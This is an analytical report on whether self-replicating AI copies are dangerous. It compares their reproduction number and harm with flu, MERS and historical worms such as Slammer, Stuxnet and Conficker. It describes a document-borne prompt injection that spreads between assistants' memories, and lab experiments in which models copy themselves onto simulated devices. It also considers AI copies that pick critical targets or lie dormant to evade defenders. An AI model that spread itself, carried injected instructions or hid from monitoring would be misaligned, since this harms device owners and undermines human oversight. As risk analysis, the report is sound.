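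### An experiment with a measured R

*Share-Borne AI Virus* does report R, but for an instruction that spreads between AI assistants, not for copies of a model. The experiment simulates people who each have a personal AI assistant. The assistants have private memories and can't contact one another, but their users exchange documents. An attacker hides an instruction in one document. If an assistant stores the instruction in its memory and later writes it into a new document, the next assistant to read that document can pick it up.

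In the larger simulations, the instruction reached 60–80% of assistants running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight hand-offs. R was between 1.3 and 2.1 early in the outbreaks and, as expected, fell below one as uninfected assistants ran out. These figures are reasonably consistent with each other. By the final-size equation, about 42% of a population would be infected at an R of 1.3 and about 82% at an R of 2.1, a range that includes the simulated 60–80%.

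This R depends on how often people in the simulation share documents. In the study's 36 smaller settings, which range from software teams to social gatherings, an assistant received an average of 1.2 documents from other assistants at the quietest level of activity and 4.6 at the busiest. If the chance of infection per document stayed the same, R would be almost four times as high at the busiest level as at the quietest.

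Before the final tests, an AI agent under human direction had improved the wording of the attack's instruction separately for each target model. The main version of the attack also relied on an outside server that the attacker controlled, and strict limits on outgoing traffic would block access to it. The measured R therefore applies to a well-prepared attack on assistants with open internet access.

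### Television boxes and simulated devices

Anthropic's October 2026 study was about whether replicators could do without data centres. Zhou and Freeman ran several tests, each on a different part of the problem.

*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 on 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, so each ran a small piece. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, according to *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026). At that speed, a thousand-token reply takes about 43 minutes, which leaves little capacity for useful work. The researchers divided up the model themselves, according to the Chinese news report *Claude团队又搞事*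 (华尔街见闻, 2026), so the test showed that the model could run on these boxes but did not measure whether it could copy itself onto them.

Another test did cover spread. The researchers set up eight cloud machines to behave like Android devices and started a worm on one of them. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model they tried that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four trials out of five, and 华尔街见闻 reports that it reached seven in the other. When the worm reaches all eight, it has made seven new infections, an average of 7/8, or 0.88, per machine. This is lower than the 0.95 from Guan and colleagues' runs only because the network is smaller, since the worm in those runs missed more than a third of the machines.

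GLM-5.2 was too large for the eight machines, so they ran a model with eight billion parameters while GLM-5.2 directed the spread from a separate server. The models on the machines couldn't have continued if someone had switched off that server. Since a controller and its subagents can count as one copy, the trials may have produced eight running models but no new copies.

The researchers also let small models leave notes for later copies. The success rate on the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If nothing else limited replication, that increase would raise an R of 0.8 to 1.5, so a replicator that starts with an R below one could rise above it as it learns. Notes that differ between lines of copies are also a source of variation. But the test covered only the set-up task, and a copy that is better at installing software isn't necessarily better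 at reaching new machines or avoiding removal.

Zhou and Freeman projected a doubling time of days for a replicator that doesn't exist yet. The doubling time alone doesn't determine R, which also depends on the average delay between generations. In the simplest epidemic model, a population that doubles every three days has an R of about 1.2 if that delay is one day and about 2.6 if it is a week. Zhou and Freeman also projected that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, which they called a rough estimate.

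Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, argued that the study showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. Nolan quotes his reasons: the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the researchers told the programs to spread, and the target machines required no password. He said the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate its headline claim. The Dispute Index reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, viewed the study more favourably, as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

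Zhou and Freeman acknowledged part of this in their original post, where they wrote that the open access makes the result an upper bound on success with real devices and that the directing model ran elsewhere. Kurtzer's point about passwords therefore concerns the size of q, which is surely lower on devices that require a login, though many cheap devices are badly secured. His point about who launched the programs is more serious, because a replicator whose copies can't start further copies has an R of zero.

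The complaint that the programs were following orders matters less, because the experiment tested whether they could replicate, not whether they would choose to. The post's main claim is a forecast that small models may be months away from replicating. Kurtzer is right that the experiments don't demonstrate such a replicator, but that doesn't refute a forecast about models that don't exist yet. The forecast's accuracy depends on whether small models keep improving at the same pace and whether the missing steps are as easy as the ones tested.

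In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) also questions the study. He thinks the threat is less novel than it seems because ordinary worms have been spreading between badly secured devices for decades.

### Spread without damage

None of the main results from these experiments measures harm. Palisade's runs ended when a new copy answered a request, and Anthropic's ended when models were running on the simulated devices. Neither organization gave the copies anything harmful to do once they had spread.

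Guan and colleagues came somewhat closer. Their worm gained full control of about 23 machines per run and used the graphics processors on some of them to plan further attacks. On a real network, this would be theft of computing power. Full control would also let an attacker delete files or halt a service. The harm would depend on whose machines they were and whether the owners had backups, but nobody relied on the test machines.

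AISI says the consequences of autonomous replication could range from "a minor annoyance", such as a persistent spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. That range is a judgement, and the experiments don't narrow it. To narrow it, researchers would have to give copies a harmful task on a realistic but isolated network and record the result, for example how many services fail and how long people need to restore them. They could then report the damage per infected machine separately from R.

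The attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* combines instructions for spreading with a goal that the attacker can change without rewriting those instructions, so R and harm need to be measured separately. The goal could be to promote a political agenda in every document, add a harmless slogan, or falsify a patient's medication list. An assistant might be more likely to discard an instruction it recognises as dangerous, and the most harmful version would then have the lowest R.

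## Diseases and computer worms: spread and damage measured separately

Epidemiologists measure spread and harm separately, but health officials once planned for pandemics with a single number. In 2007 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) graded flu pandemics by their case-fatality ratio, the share of patients who die. According to the CDC's *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (2017), the agency assumed that any future pandemic would make 30% of Americans ill, so the index ignored differences in spread. If two pandemics have the same case-fatality ratio but one makes 10% of people ill and the other 30%, the second kills three times as many. Treating R as a measure of danger has the opposite flaw, because it ignores severity.

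The CDC has since replaced the index with a framework that gives each pandemic two scores, as described in *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics* (Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2013). Transmissibility gets a score from 1 to 5, based on measures such as the share of a community that falls ill, the share of household members who catch the disease from a patient, and R0. Clinical severity gets a score from 1 to 7, based on the share of patients who go to hospital, the case-fatality ratio, and the ratio of deaths to hospital admissions. Officials plot the two scores on separate axes.

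Early in a pandemic, when data are poor, health officials judge only whether the scores for spread and severity are each likely to be low or high. This is enough to guide the first response. If the disease is severe, officials may try to get early treatment to everyone who is ill. If it is mild but spreads widely, they may try to slow it and prepare for many absences from schools and workplaces.

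The 2009 swine flu pandemic scored 3 for transmissibility and 2 for severity. Its R0 was about 1.4, and it made about 20% of Americans ill, of whom about 0.02% died. The 1918 pandemic scored near the top on both measures.

Even within one pandemic, a disease can infect a larger share of one age group but kill a larger share of another. Reed and colleagues report that swine flu made 26% of people under 18 ill and killed 0.005% of those patients. Among people over 65, it made 15% ill and killed 0.18% of them. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives about 1.3 deaths per 100,000 young people and 27 per 100,000 older people. People over 65 were the age group with the least illness, but their death rate was about 20 times that of people under 18, the group with the most.

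Multiplication works here, unlike in a danger score built from grades, because both figures are counts of people. It also helps that one patient's chance of dying usually doesn't depend on how many others are ill, although it does when hospitals fill up. The World Health Organization's framework for assessing pandemic influenza therefore measures the load on health care as well as transmissibility and the seriousness of the disease. Pung and Lee (2019) tested the framework in Singapore in *Implementing the World Health Organization Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment framework*.

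### A deadly disease that spreads poorly

Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) is a viral disease that people catch from camels and sometimes from one another. Most estimates of its R0 are between 0.32 and 1.3, according to *The global spread of Middle East respiratory syndrome*, but in hospital outbreaks R0 has ranged from 2 to 6.7 and sometimes higher. By July 2023, countries had reported 2,605 confirmed cases and 936 deaths, a case-fatality ratio of 36%, according to *Epidemiology and Scenario Simulations of the Middle East Respiratory Syndrome Corona Virus*.

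The true ratio is probably lower, because people with mild symptoms are less likely to get tested. For the same reason, the first US estimate for swine flu in 2009 was about ten times too high. But even a tenth of 36% would put MERS well inside the CDC's highest band for case fatality, which starts at 1%.

MERS has also lasted longer than SARS, a related disease that spread more easily. *Comparative epidemiology of Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus* reports that SARS had an R0 of about 2, killed 9.6% of patients and died out within eight months. MERS was still causing sporadic cases after more than four years. It persists because camels keep infecting people. *Global status of Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus in dromedary camels* reports that, as of 2018, nobody had shown sustained spread between people outside hospitals. *Modelling transmission of Middle East respiratory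 syndrome coronavirus in camel populations* therefore examines whether vaccinating camels could prevent human cases.

Suppose a mild disease with R = 1.5 enters a city of a million people and kills one in 10,000 of those it infects. The final-size equation gives about 583,000 infections, which means about 58 deaths.

Suppose a deadly disease with R = 0.8 enters the same city 1,000 separate times. Each introduction leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cases, or about 5,000 cases in all. If 35% of the patients die, the disease kills 1,750 people, 30 times as many as the mild one. Thirty-four introductions would be enough for it to kill more people than the mild disease.

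The comparison depends on the size of the city, because the mild disease's death toll grows with the population. In a country of 30 million, the mild disease would also kill about 1,750 people. The deadly disease's toll depends on the number of introductions. Officials could halve it by preventing half of them, perhaps by vaccinating animals, without changing R. If they instead halved R to 0.4, each introduction would lead to about 1.7 cases, and around 580 people would still die.

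An R below one therefore does not prove safety. The harm from an AI replicator with a low R would likewise depend on how often people released it and what each copy did before it disappeared.

### Five worms and the damage they did

Computer worms also have a long record, but researchers usually have to estimate the number of infected machines indirectly. Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft database software in 2003, sent copies of itself to random internet addresses. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) monitored blocks of addresses that few or no real computers used, and recorded the sources of the copies that arrived there. They counted 74,856 infected addresses in half an hour and treated this as a minimum. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) used the same method for a worm that attacked firewall software in 2004, and estimated that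 it infected at most 12,000 computers.

Conficker, which appeared in 2008, made infected Windows computers contact a changing list of web addresses for instructions. Researchers took over many of those addresses and logged the machines that connected to them. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report on the international effort to stop the worm, estimates that between 5 and 13 million machines were infected one year after the worm's release. Symantec, a security company, monitored traffic to the attackers' control servers for Stuxnet, a worm aimed at industrial equipment, and found about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010.

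The count for NotPetya, which struck in June 2017, is less certain. Microsoft (2017) reported over 12,500 affected machines in Ukraine and infections in 64 other countries. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* reports that the total in Microsoft's data was below 20,000. But Fortune (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk alone had to replace tens of thousands of PCs and servers, so Microsoft's early figure was probably much too low.

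| Worm | Computers infected | Main damage |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker (2008) | 5–13 million | Spam and sales of fake antivirus software |
| Stuxnet (discovered in 2010) | About 100,000 | Possibly about 1,000 broken uranium centrifuges |
| Slammer (2003) | At least 75,000 | Network outages, cancelled flights, failed cash machines |
| NotPetya (2017) | Uncertain, probably tens of thousands or more | Billions of dollars in losses, hospital systems down for weeks |
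| Witty (2004) | At most 12,000 | Erased data and disabled computers |

These five worms refute the idea that the worm with the most copies always does the most harm. But they are among the most famous worms, so we can't infer from them how spread and damage are related in worms generally.

### Witty's payload

A worm's payload is the part that does something other than spread. Witty's payload overwrote random parts of the hard disk. After infecting a computer, Witty sent 20,000 packets of data to infect others, damaged a piece of the disk, and repeated the cycle until the machine crashed or someone restarted it. Many victims lost their computers permanently, even though they had installed a firewall and the flaw Witty exploited had become public only the day before.

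The payload also reduced Witty's ability to spread, since a crashed computer can't infect others. Shannon and Moore think crashes were the main reason half of the infected machines had stopped transmitting the worm within twelve hours. A destructive payload lowers R by raising the loss rate, much as a disease that kills patients quickly leaves them less time to infect others.

The Witty worm's payload disabled infected machines too slowly to stop the worm from spreading. About 12,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses of the kind Witty targeted belonged to vulnerable computers. At the average rate that Shannon and Moore measured, 357 packets per second, an infected machine would have reached about 3.6 vulnerable ones per hour at the start. To keep R at one, the payload would have had to disable the average machine within about 17 minutes. Witty infected most of the vulnerable computers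 in 45 minutes, while most of the infected machines were still running.

### Stuxnet's target

Stuxnet infected around eight times as many computers as Witty but probably did little harm to nearly all of them. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) explains that the worm looked for computers running Siemens software used to program industrial controllers, the small computers that operate machinery. If it found the right equipment, it changed the controllers' code and hid the change from the operators. About 60% of the infected computers were in Iran. Symantec calls the infections beyond the intended targets "collateral damage".

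Stuxnet's makers limited its spread. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers. Wider spread would have made it more likely that someone would discover the worm before it damaged its target.

Stuxnet's likely target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the largest number it had installed. Stuxnet's code could briefly speed up a motor to about the point at which an Iranian centrifuge's rotor would fly apart.

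Albright and colleagues consider Stuxnet a plausible but unproven cause of the centrifuge failures. The centrifuges often broke without it, and outsiders could not confirm that the plant used the electronic components that the worm attacked. If the worm was responsible, nearly all of its serious damage came from the few infected computers that could reach the plant's controllers. Averaging the damage over 100,000 machines would greatly understate the harm done through those few and overstate it for the rest.

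### What the operators wanted

The Conficker worm had no fixed payload. Its unknown author could use it to send new instructions to millions of computers, and for months security researchers worried about what those would be. Phillip Porras, a researcher who studied it, warned in 2009 that the worm might be able to disrupt "not just countries, but the Internet itself".

In April 2009, some of the infected computers received a program that sent spam and another that tried to sell their owners fake antivirus software. A criminal group seems to have rented access to the computers from the worm's author. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) connects the fake antivirus software to a fraud ring that took $72 million. Even if all of this money had come through Conficker, it would be only about $14 for each of five million machines.

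It is unclear why Conficker did so little damage. The people who fought it believe they prevented worse by blocking the web addresses from which it could get instructions. The worm at first generated 250 new addresses a day. Its author then raised the number to 50,000, and the group had less than three weeks to organise cooperation with more than 100 countries. But the Rendon Group also writes that the author didn't seem to have tried very hard and may have been scared off by the attention. Conficker therefore shows that a huge population of infected machines can do little damage, but it doesn't show that such a population is safe when nobody fights it.

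Conficker is also the nearest real example of a population that nobody can remove. Asghari and colleagues found that nearly a million computers were still infected six years later, and that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference. As many as 500,000 may still have been infected in 2019, according to *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019). The criminals had given up on these machines years before. The infections persisted because owners hadn't cleaned or replaced their computers, and because internet providers may have seen little reason to act against a worm that was no longer doing anything.

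NotPetya locked files and demanded a ransom, but the White House said in 2018 that the Russian military had launched it as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, and that it had caused billions of dollars in damage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), which announced charges against Russian intelligence officers over this and other attacks, put the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. Even if NotPetya infected 200,000 computers, ten times Microsoft's early figure, those losses alone would come to about $5,000 per machine.

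The three victims were a FedEx subsidiary, a large US drug company and Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals. Heritage Valley lost its computer systems for surgery, radiology and other critical services for about a week, and its administrative systems for almost a month. None of the three was part of Ukraine's government or had an obvious role in the conflict. So an operator's intentions can explain why a worm is destructive without limiting whom it harms. Stuxnet's code checked for particular equipment before doing damage, whereas NotPetya damaged machines far from its apparent target.

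### When spreading does the damage

Slammer is the best counterexample to treating spread and harm as completely separate, because it had no malicious payload and only sent out copies of itself. Each copy fitted into a single 404-byte packet, and each infected machine sent these packets as fast as its internet connection allowed, about 4,000 per second on average in the early phase.

This traffic filled the connections of many organisations and crashed some of their network equipment. Airlines cancelled flights. Some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working, as did terminals used by emergency call staff in Bellevue, Washington. Within an hour, many network administrators had begun to block the traffic, which relieved the congestion. By then Slammer had infected almost every computer it could.

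The Morris worm of 1988 did similar harm. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote it to spread across the early internet and gave it no instructions to damage files. It checked whether a computer already had a copy, but it was supposed to install itself anyway one time in seven, so that administrators couldn't keep it out by faking an infection. Copies piled up on the same machines until many became too slow to use. A common estimate is that the worm reached about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time.

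Growth itself can therefore do damage, but R is a poor measure of this damage too. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers as the later Slammer study, reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Infections by Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled every 37 minutes. If we ignore losses, these figures imply that an infected machine made about 290 new infections per hour with Slammer and 1.1 with Code Red while targets were plentiful.

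If owners removed Slammer from their machines after an hour on average and Code Red after 11 days, both worms would start with an R of about 290, but only Slammer would spread fast enough to flood networks within minutes. Outbreak size doesn't explain the difference either, because Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines, almost five times the minimum count for Slammer. The load on a network depends on how many packets each machine sends per second and how large they are. For the Morris worm, the important figure was the number of copies on each computer.

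Overload of this kind tends to limit itself. Slammer's growth slowed because infected machines competed for the same connections. Victims can usually recover by blocking the traffic and restarting their equipment. But if an emergency call centre fails, people could die before anyone restores the service. A worm that overloaded many such services at once could do much more harm than either Slammer or the Morris worm.

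Unlike Slammer, AI copies would probably burden processors and memory more than networks. Sending the 119-gigabyte model from Air and colleagues' experiment once takes as much data as an average machine infected with Slammer sent in about 20 hours. But Slammer constantly tried to infect random addresses, whereas an AI copy would send a model only after breaking into a suitable machine, and today's networks can carry far more traffic. A copy that takes over a company's only graphics processor stops the company from using it, whatever the copy is trying to do.

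### Where the comparisons break down

Early measurements of severity are useful for diseases because the harm done by a strain of flu usually doesn't change overnight. If a virus has killed one patient in 5,000 so far, doctors have some basis for predicting what will happen to the next 5,000. But AI copies could spend months sending spam and then all start deleting files, so their past behaviour would be a poor guide to what they were able to do.

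Reed and colleagues also built their scales from a century of flu pandemics and seasons, so they knew roughly what a mild or a severe pandemic looks like. Nobody has watched a population of AI copies grow, do harm and end outside a laboratory, which leaves us without a comparable range of outcomes for grading a new one.

Conficker is a closer parallel because its author could give infected machines new tasks. Shannon and Moore had warned in 2004 that networks of hijacked computers were a more sinister threat than ordinary worms, partly because operators could easily change what the networks did. But Conficker's machines relied on a person for new tasks. Although defenders couldn't clean most of the machines, they could stop them from getting instructions, and that seems to have been enough. It might not be enough against AI copies that make their own plans, because they would still be running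 and able to choose new tasks after being cut off from their creator.

AI copies could also respond to defenders faster. Conficker's author released five versions in less than five months, several designed to get around specific countermeasures. That was quick for a person, but an AI copy that fails to break into one machine might try another method within minutes. Guan and colleagues' laboratory worm already planned a separate attack for each machine.

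Choosing targets could matter even more. Suppose one computer in 10,000 controls something critical. A worm that spreads at random has to infect about 80,000 computers to reach eight critical ones. Copies that could recognise those eight and break into them directly would need only eight infections, an outbreak so small that it would give investigators almost no warning. Stuxnet's makers chose their target, but Symantec estimated that the work may have taken five to ten core developers six months, and that they would have needed the plans of the target's control system before they started. A sufficiently capable AI copy might be able to work out how to attack such a system after getting inside.

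Moore and colleagues noted in 2003 that a worm as fast as Slammer could stop sending traffic after ten minutes and lie dormant on more than 75,000 machines, many of which might never be identified. AI copies that could judge when they were likely to attract attention might do the same. They would appear to have stopped spreading and to be doing no harm, so measurements of both spread and damage would be misleading.

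In other ways, the comparison with worms overstates the danger of AI copies. Slammer needed only 376 bytes of code and could run on any computer with the right flaw. A capable AI model can run on far fewer computers and takes much longer to copy. Its flexibility also gives it more ways to fail. A simple worm repeats the same steps on every machine, while an AI copy may misunderstand its situation, refuse to continue or spend days on a plan that can't work.

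## Per-copy capability, and whether numbers can make up for it

The weak copies on television boxes outnumbered the strong copies in power networks by 500 to one. Whether that many copies can make up for their weakness depends on the task. On some tasks the copies' results add up, so 500 copies that each do a five-hundredth of a strong copy's work equal one strong copy. On others, a single copy has to complete a long series of steps, and matching one strong copy could take more weak copies than there are computers in the world.

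### Tasks whose results add up

Spam is the simplest case. If each of 100,000 copies sends 1,000 messages a day, and one message in a million fools its reader, the copies fool 100 people a day. A group of 200 more capable copies, whose messages were ten times as likely to fool a reader, would have to send 50,000 messages each per day to match that.

Flooding a server works similarly but requires a minimum number of copies. If a server can handle 100,000 requests per second and each copy sends five per second, the attack does little until there are about 20,000 copies. Beyond that, ordinary users start to lose access.

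Extra copies help with password guessing only if they guess different passwords or attack different accounts. Copies of one model will probably start with the same common passwords, so unless they divide up the list, a thousand copies may try few passwords that a single copy wouldn't. Many accounts also lock after a few wrong guesses. Extra copies therefore help much more against a million accounts, some of which have weak passwords, than against one particular account.

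Besides extortion, Kinniment and colleagues list manipulation and paying people to commit crimes as "low-tech" threats that large populations could scale up. For such tasks, the number of copies is a reasonable guide to the harm.

### Long chains of steps

Suppose a task has n steps, a copy completes each step with probability r, and any failure ends the attempt. The copy then finishes the task with probability rⁿ. At 90% reliability per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 0.5% of the time. If N copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

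1 − (1 − rⁿ)^N,

which is 99.4% for 1,000 copies. Here numbers do make up for weakness. But at 50% reliability per step, one attempt succeeds about once in a quadrillion tries, and a billion copies have a combined chance of only about one in a million.

The table gives the number of independent copies that would have at least an even chance of one success.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
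|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 2 | 135 | 26,000 |
| 70% | 25 | 39 million | 2 quadrillion |
| 50% | 710 | 780 trillion | about 10³⁰ |

The number of copies needed rises exponentially with the length of the task. Ten more steps multiply it by about 2.9 if reliability is 90% per step, and by about 1,000 if it is 50%. A small gain in reliability, from 90% to 95% per step, makes a copy about 15 times as likely to finish the 50-step task, which helps as much as having 15 times as many copies.

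Few real tasks have a set number of steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model might be equally likely to fail at each point in a task, in which case the horizon would work like a half-life. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete a two-hour task a quarter of the time, a ten-hour task about once in 1,000 attempts, and a 20-hour task about once in a million. A thousand independent copies could therefore manage tasks about ten times as long as one copy's horizon, and a million copies could manage tasks about 20 times as long.

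If the horizon doubles to two hours, the chance of completing the 20-hour task rises from one in a million to one in 1,000. For this task, one doubling helps as much as a thousandfold increase in copies. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon for hacking tasks, measured at 80% reliability, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Later models beat that trend. A replicator can therefore gain more from five months of model improvement than from a large increase in copies.

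### How real tasks depart from the formula

The steps of real tasks aren't equally hard, and one very hard step can lower the chance of success more than dozens of easy ones. Help Net Security reports that in AISI's tests, a model completed a 32-step simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts but a 7-step one in only 3 of 10. If the steps within each attack had been equally hard, the model's reliability would have been about 98% per step on the long attack and 84% on the short one.

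Success also falls faster with task length for some models than for others. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of more than 23,000 attempts by ten models, average success fell from 76% on short tasks to about 51% on tasks roughly four times as long, which is better than the formula's prediction of about 34%. But Qwen3 30B succeeded only 22% of the time when the formula predicted 33%. The study attributes this to an agent's tendency to persist in a mistake once it has made one.

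Individual steps may also get harder when they belong to a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open-weight models a short version of a task and a version with twice as many steps. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the opening steps of the longer version, even though those steps were the same in both. Much of the effect came from the longer lists that the models had to read. Short tests may therefore overstate how reliable a model would be in a long attack.

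The formula's most questionable assumption is that any failure ends the attempt. Suppose a copy can tell when a step has failed and can try it up to five times. A 50% chance per try then becomes a 97% chance per step, and the chance of finishing the 50-step task rises from one in a quadrillion to about 20%. Being able to notice mistakes can raise the chance of success more than adding any realistic number of copies.

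Small models are poor at judging which of their own attempts succeeded. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a consumer device, by having it make 32 attempts at each of a set of computing tasks. On one task, it succeeded once but rated 31 of its attempts as successes. On 100 tasks from one benchmark, it produced at least one correct solution for 85%, but when it chose which attempt to submit, it got only 54% right, compared with 42% for a random choice.

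This weakness matters less when the result of an attempt shows whether it worked. A copy that breaks into a computer knows at once that it has succeeded, because it gets access. A population of copies that tried to design a biological weapon might produce a thousand designs without knowing which, if any, would work. Finding out would take laboratory work, so extra designs would help much less than extra break-in attempts.

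### Why identical copies fail together

The formula for N copies also assumes that they fail independently, but copies with the same weights share the same blind spots. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a model can't do a task at all, and a 1% chance that each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of success. One copy then succeeds with a probability of one in 100,000. The chance that at least one of a million copies succeeds is about 1%, and adding more copies can't raise it above 1%. Using the one in 100,000 figure in the formula would wrongly make success almost certain.

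Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that if a model's chance of success varies from task to task, a formula based on its average success rate overstates what repeated attempts achieve. As attempts increase, the share of tasks solved levels off at the share the model can ever solve.

Repeated runs of one model are a close substitute for identical copies working separately, so existing test data show how often such copies succeed or fail together. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's runs of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed. That figure would have been about 60% if a system's chance of success depended only on a task's length and every run were independent.

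Strong models show some sign of the same pattern. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of software development, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game-building tasks on its first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, three attempts would have solved about 22. With only 29 tasks, that gap could be partly luck.

Still, many attempts by a weak model can match one by a strong model. Suvarna and colleagues compared Tmax-9B, another small model, with the much larger GLM-5.2. On the easier of two benchmarks, Tmax-9B solved 55% of tasks in one attempt and 84% in at least one of 32, while GLM-5.2 solved 73% in one. On the harder benchmark, Tmax-9B with 32 attempts and GLM-5.2 with one both solved about 62%. By this measure, 32 weak copies do roughly as well as one strong copy, or somewhat better, provided something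 outside the model identifies the successful attempts.

These averages hide tasks on which the exchange fails. GLM-5.2 solved one task in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B solved it in none, although its own estimate of its chances was 88%. But 32 failures don't prove that a task is impossible for a model, because they are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. Even at a rate of 1%, at least one of a thousand independent copies would almost certainly succeed. Determining whether a model succeeds rarely or never takes far more attempts than most studies include.

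Some evidence, however, suggests that numbers can make up for limited capability. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that repeated attempts can raise success to nearly 100% on some hard problems in mathematics and software, and in attacks on AI systems' safeguards. Repetition works well when the model can do a task but does it unreliably. A population facing varied targets will probably meet some tasks like these and others that none of its copies can do.

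Shared errors also limit how much a population of copies gains by pooling their answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.906 between the errors of two answers from the same model. With n answers and a correlation of ρ, the average is only as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers. Thirty answers were therefore worth about 1.1 independent ones. If one copy mistakes a trap for an easy target, a vote among the other copies is unlikely to correct it.

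Running several different models could reduce this problem. In the same study, the correlation between different models was lower but still 0.591, so answers from 30 models would be worth about 1.7 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to share more errors if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) helps explain why mixing models has limits. It tested how well models read a teammate in the card game Hanabi, and found that copies of one model erred together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Mixing models removed the part of this excess that came from using the same model, but most of it arose because some teammates were hard for every model to read.

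### When failed attempts warn defenders

So far, a failed attempt has cost the population nothing. In a real attack, it may alert the people who run the target. Suppose copies try one after another, each try succeeds with probability p, and after each failure there is a probability a that defenders close the way in for good. Either a copy succeeds or the defenders close the target, and the chance that success comes first is

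p / (p + a(1 − p)).

For the 50-step task at 90% reliability per step, each copy's chance of success, p, is about 0.5%. If one failure in ten leads defenders to close the target, an unlimited supply of copies has only about a 5% chance of ever succeeding. Without alerts, a thousand copies would have a 99.4% chance. Copies with 99% reliability per step would have about a 94% chance against the same defenders, because they would usually succeed within one or two tries.

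Extra copies can even make success less likely. Suppose a population includes one strong copy that gets a single try at breaking into a particular system, with a 60% chance of success. If 20 weak copies try first, they will probably alert the defenders, and the chance that any copy succeeds falls to about 11%.

The effect is smaller if any target will do. With a 5% chance at each of a thousand separate targets, the copies would break into about 50. Defenders can prevent many of these break-ins if they share what they learn, since a patch prompted by one failed attack can protect the other 999 targets.

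In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested AI attackers with and without AI defenders that strengthened the network and responded to intrusions. On simulated networks of 6 and 30 machines, the best defence cut the attacker's success from 100% to zero. Across all scenarios, the attacker's success with a defender present ranged from zero to 55%. Most of the researchers work for companies that sell security products or training, and the defenders could act on every machine at a speed few real security teams can match. Still, the results suggest that a test on an undefended network can badly overstate an attacker's chances.

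### Replication as evidence of capability

The main objection to treating R and capability as separate is that replication is a demanding skill. To keep R above one against competent defenders, copies have to repeatedly find ways into other computers, get a model running there and avoid removal, all without help. Copies that can do this can probably do other dangerous things. On this view, an R above one is some evidence of how capable each copy is.

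The objection is right about some environments. In Crawley and Tanaka's terms, the success rate q has to exceed μ/κ, so the skill a replicator needs depends on its loss rate, μ. Suppose each success adds one copy. On neglected household devices, a copy might survive for 1,000 attempts and need only one success to replace itself. On a network whose defenders remove half of the copies in the time one attempt takes, more than half of attempts have to succeed. An R of 1.1 could therefore come from a very weak copy on the neglected devices, but would require a very reliable one on the defended network.

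A worm can pass the easier test without any intelligence. Slammer did, because tens of thousands of computers had the same flaw and almost nobody resisted at first.

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new replicator's copies are strong. If 99% of strong replicators and 90% of weak ones could reach an R above one on unprotected devices, seeing the new replicator do so should raise that estimate only to 11%. If 50% of strong replicators but only 1% of weak ones could do so on well-defended networks, seeing it happen there should raise the estimate from 10% to 85%. The percentages are invented, but the conclusion depends only on how much more likely strong replicators are than weak ones to succeed in each place.

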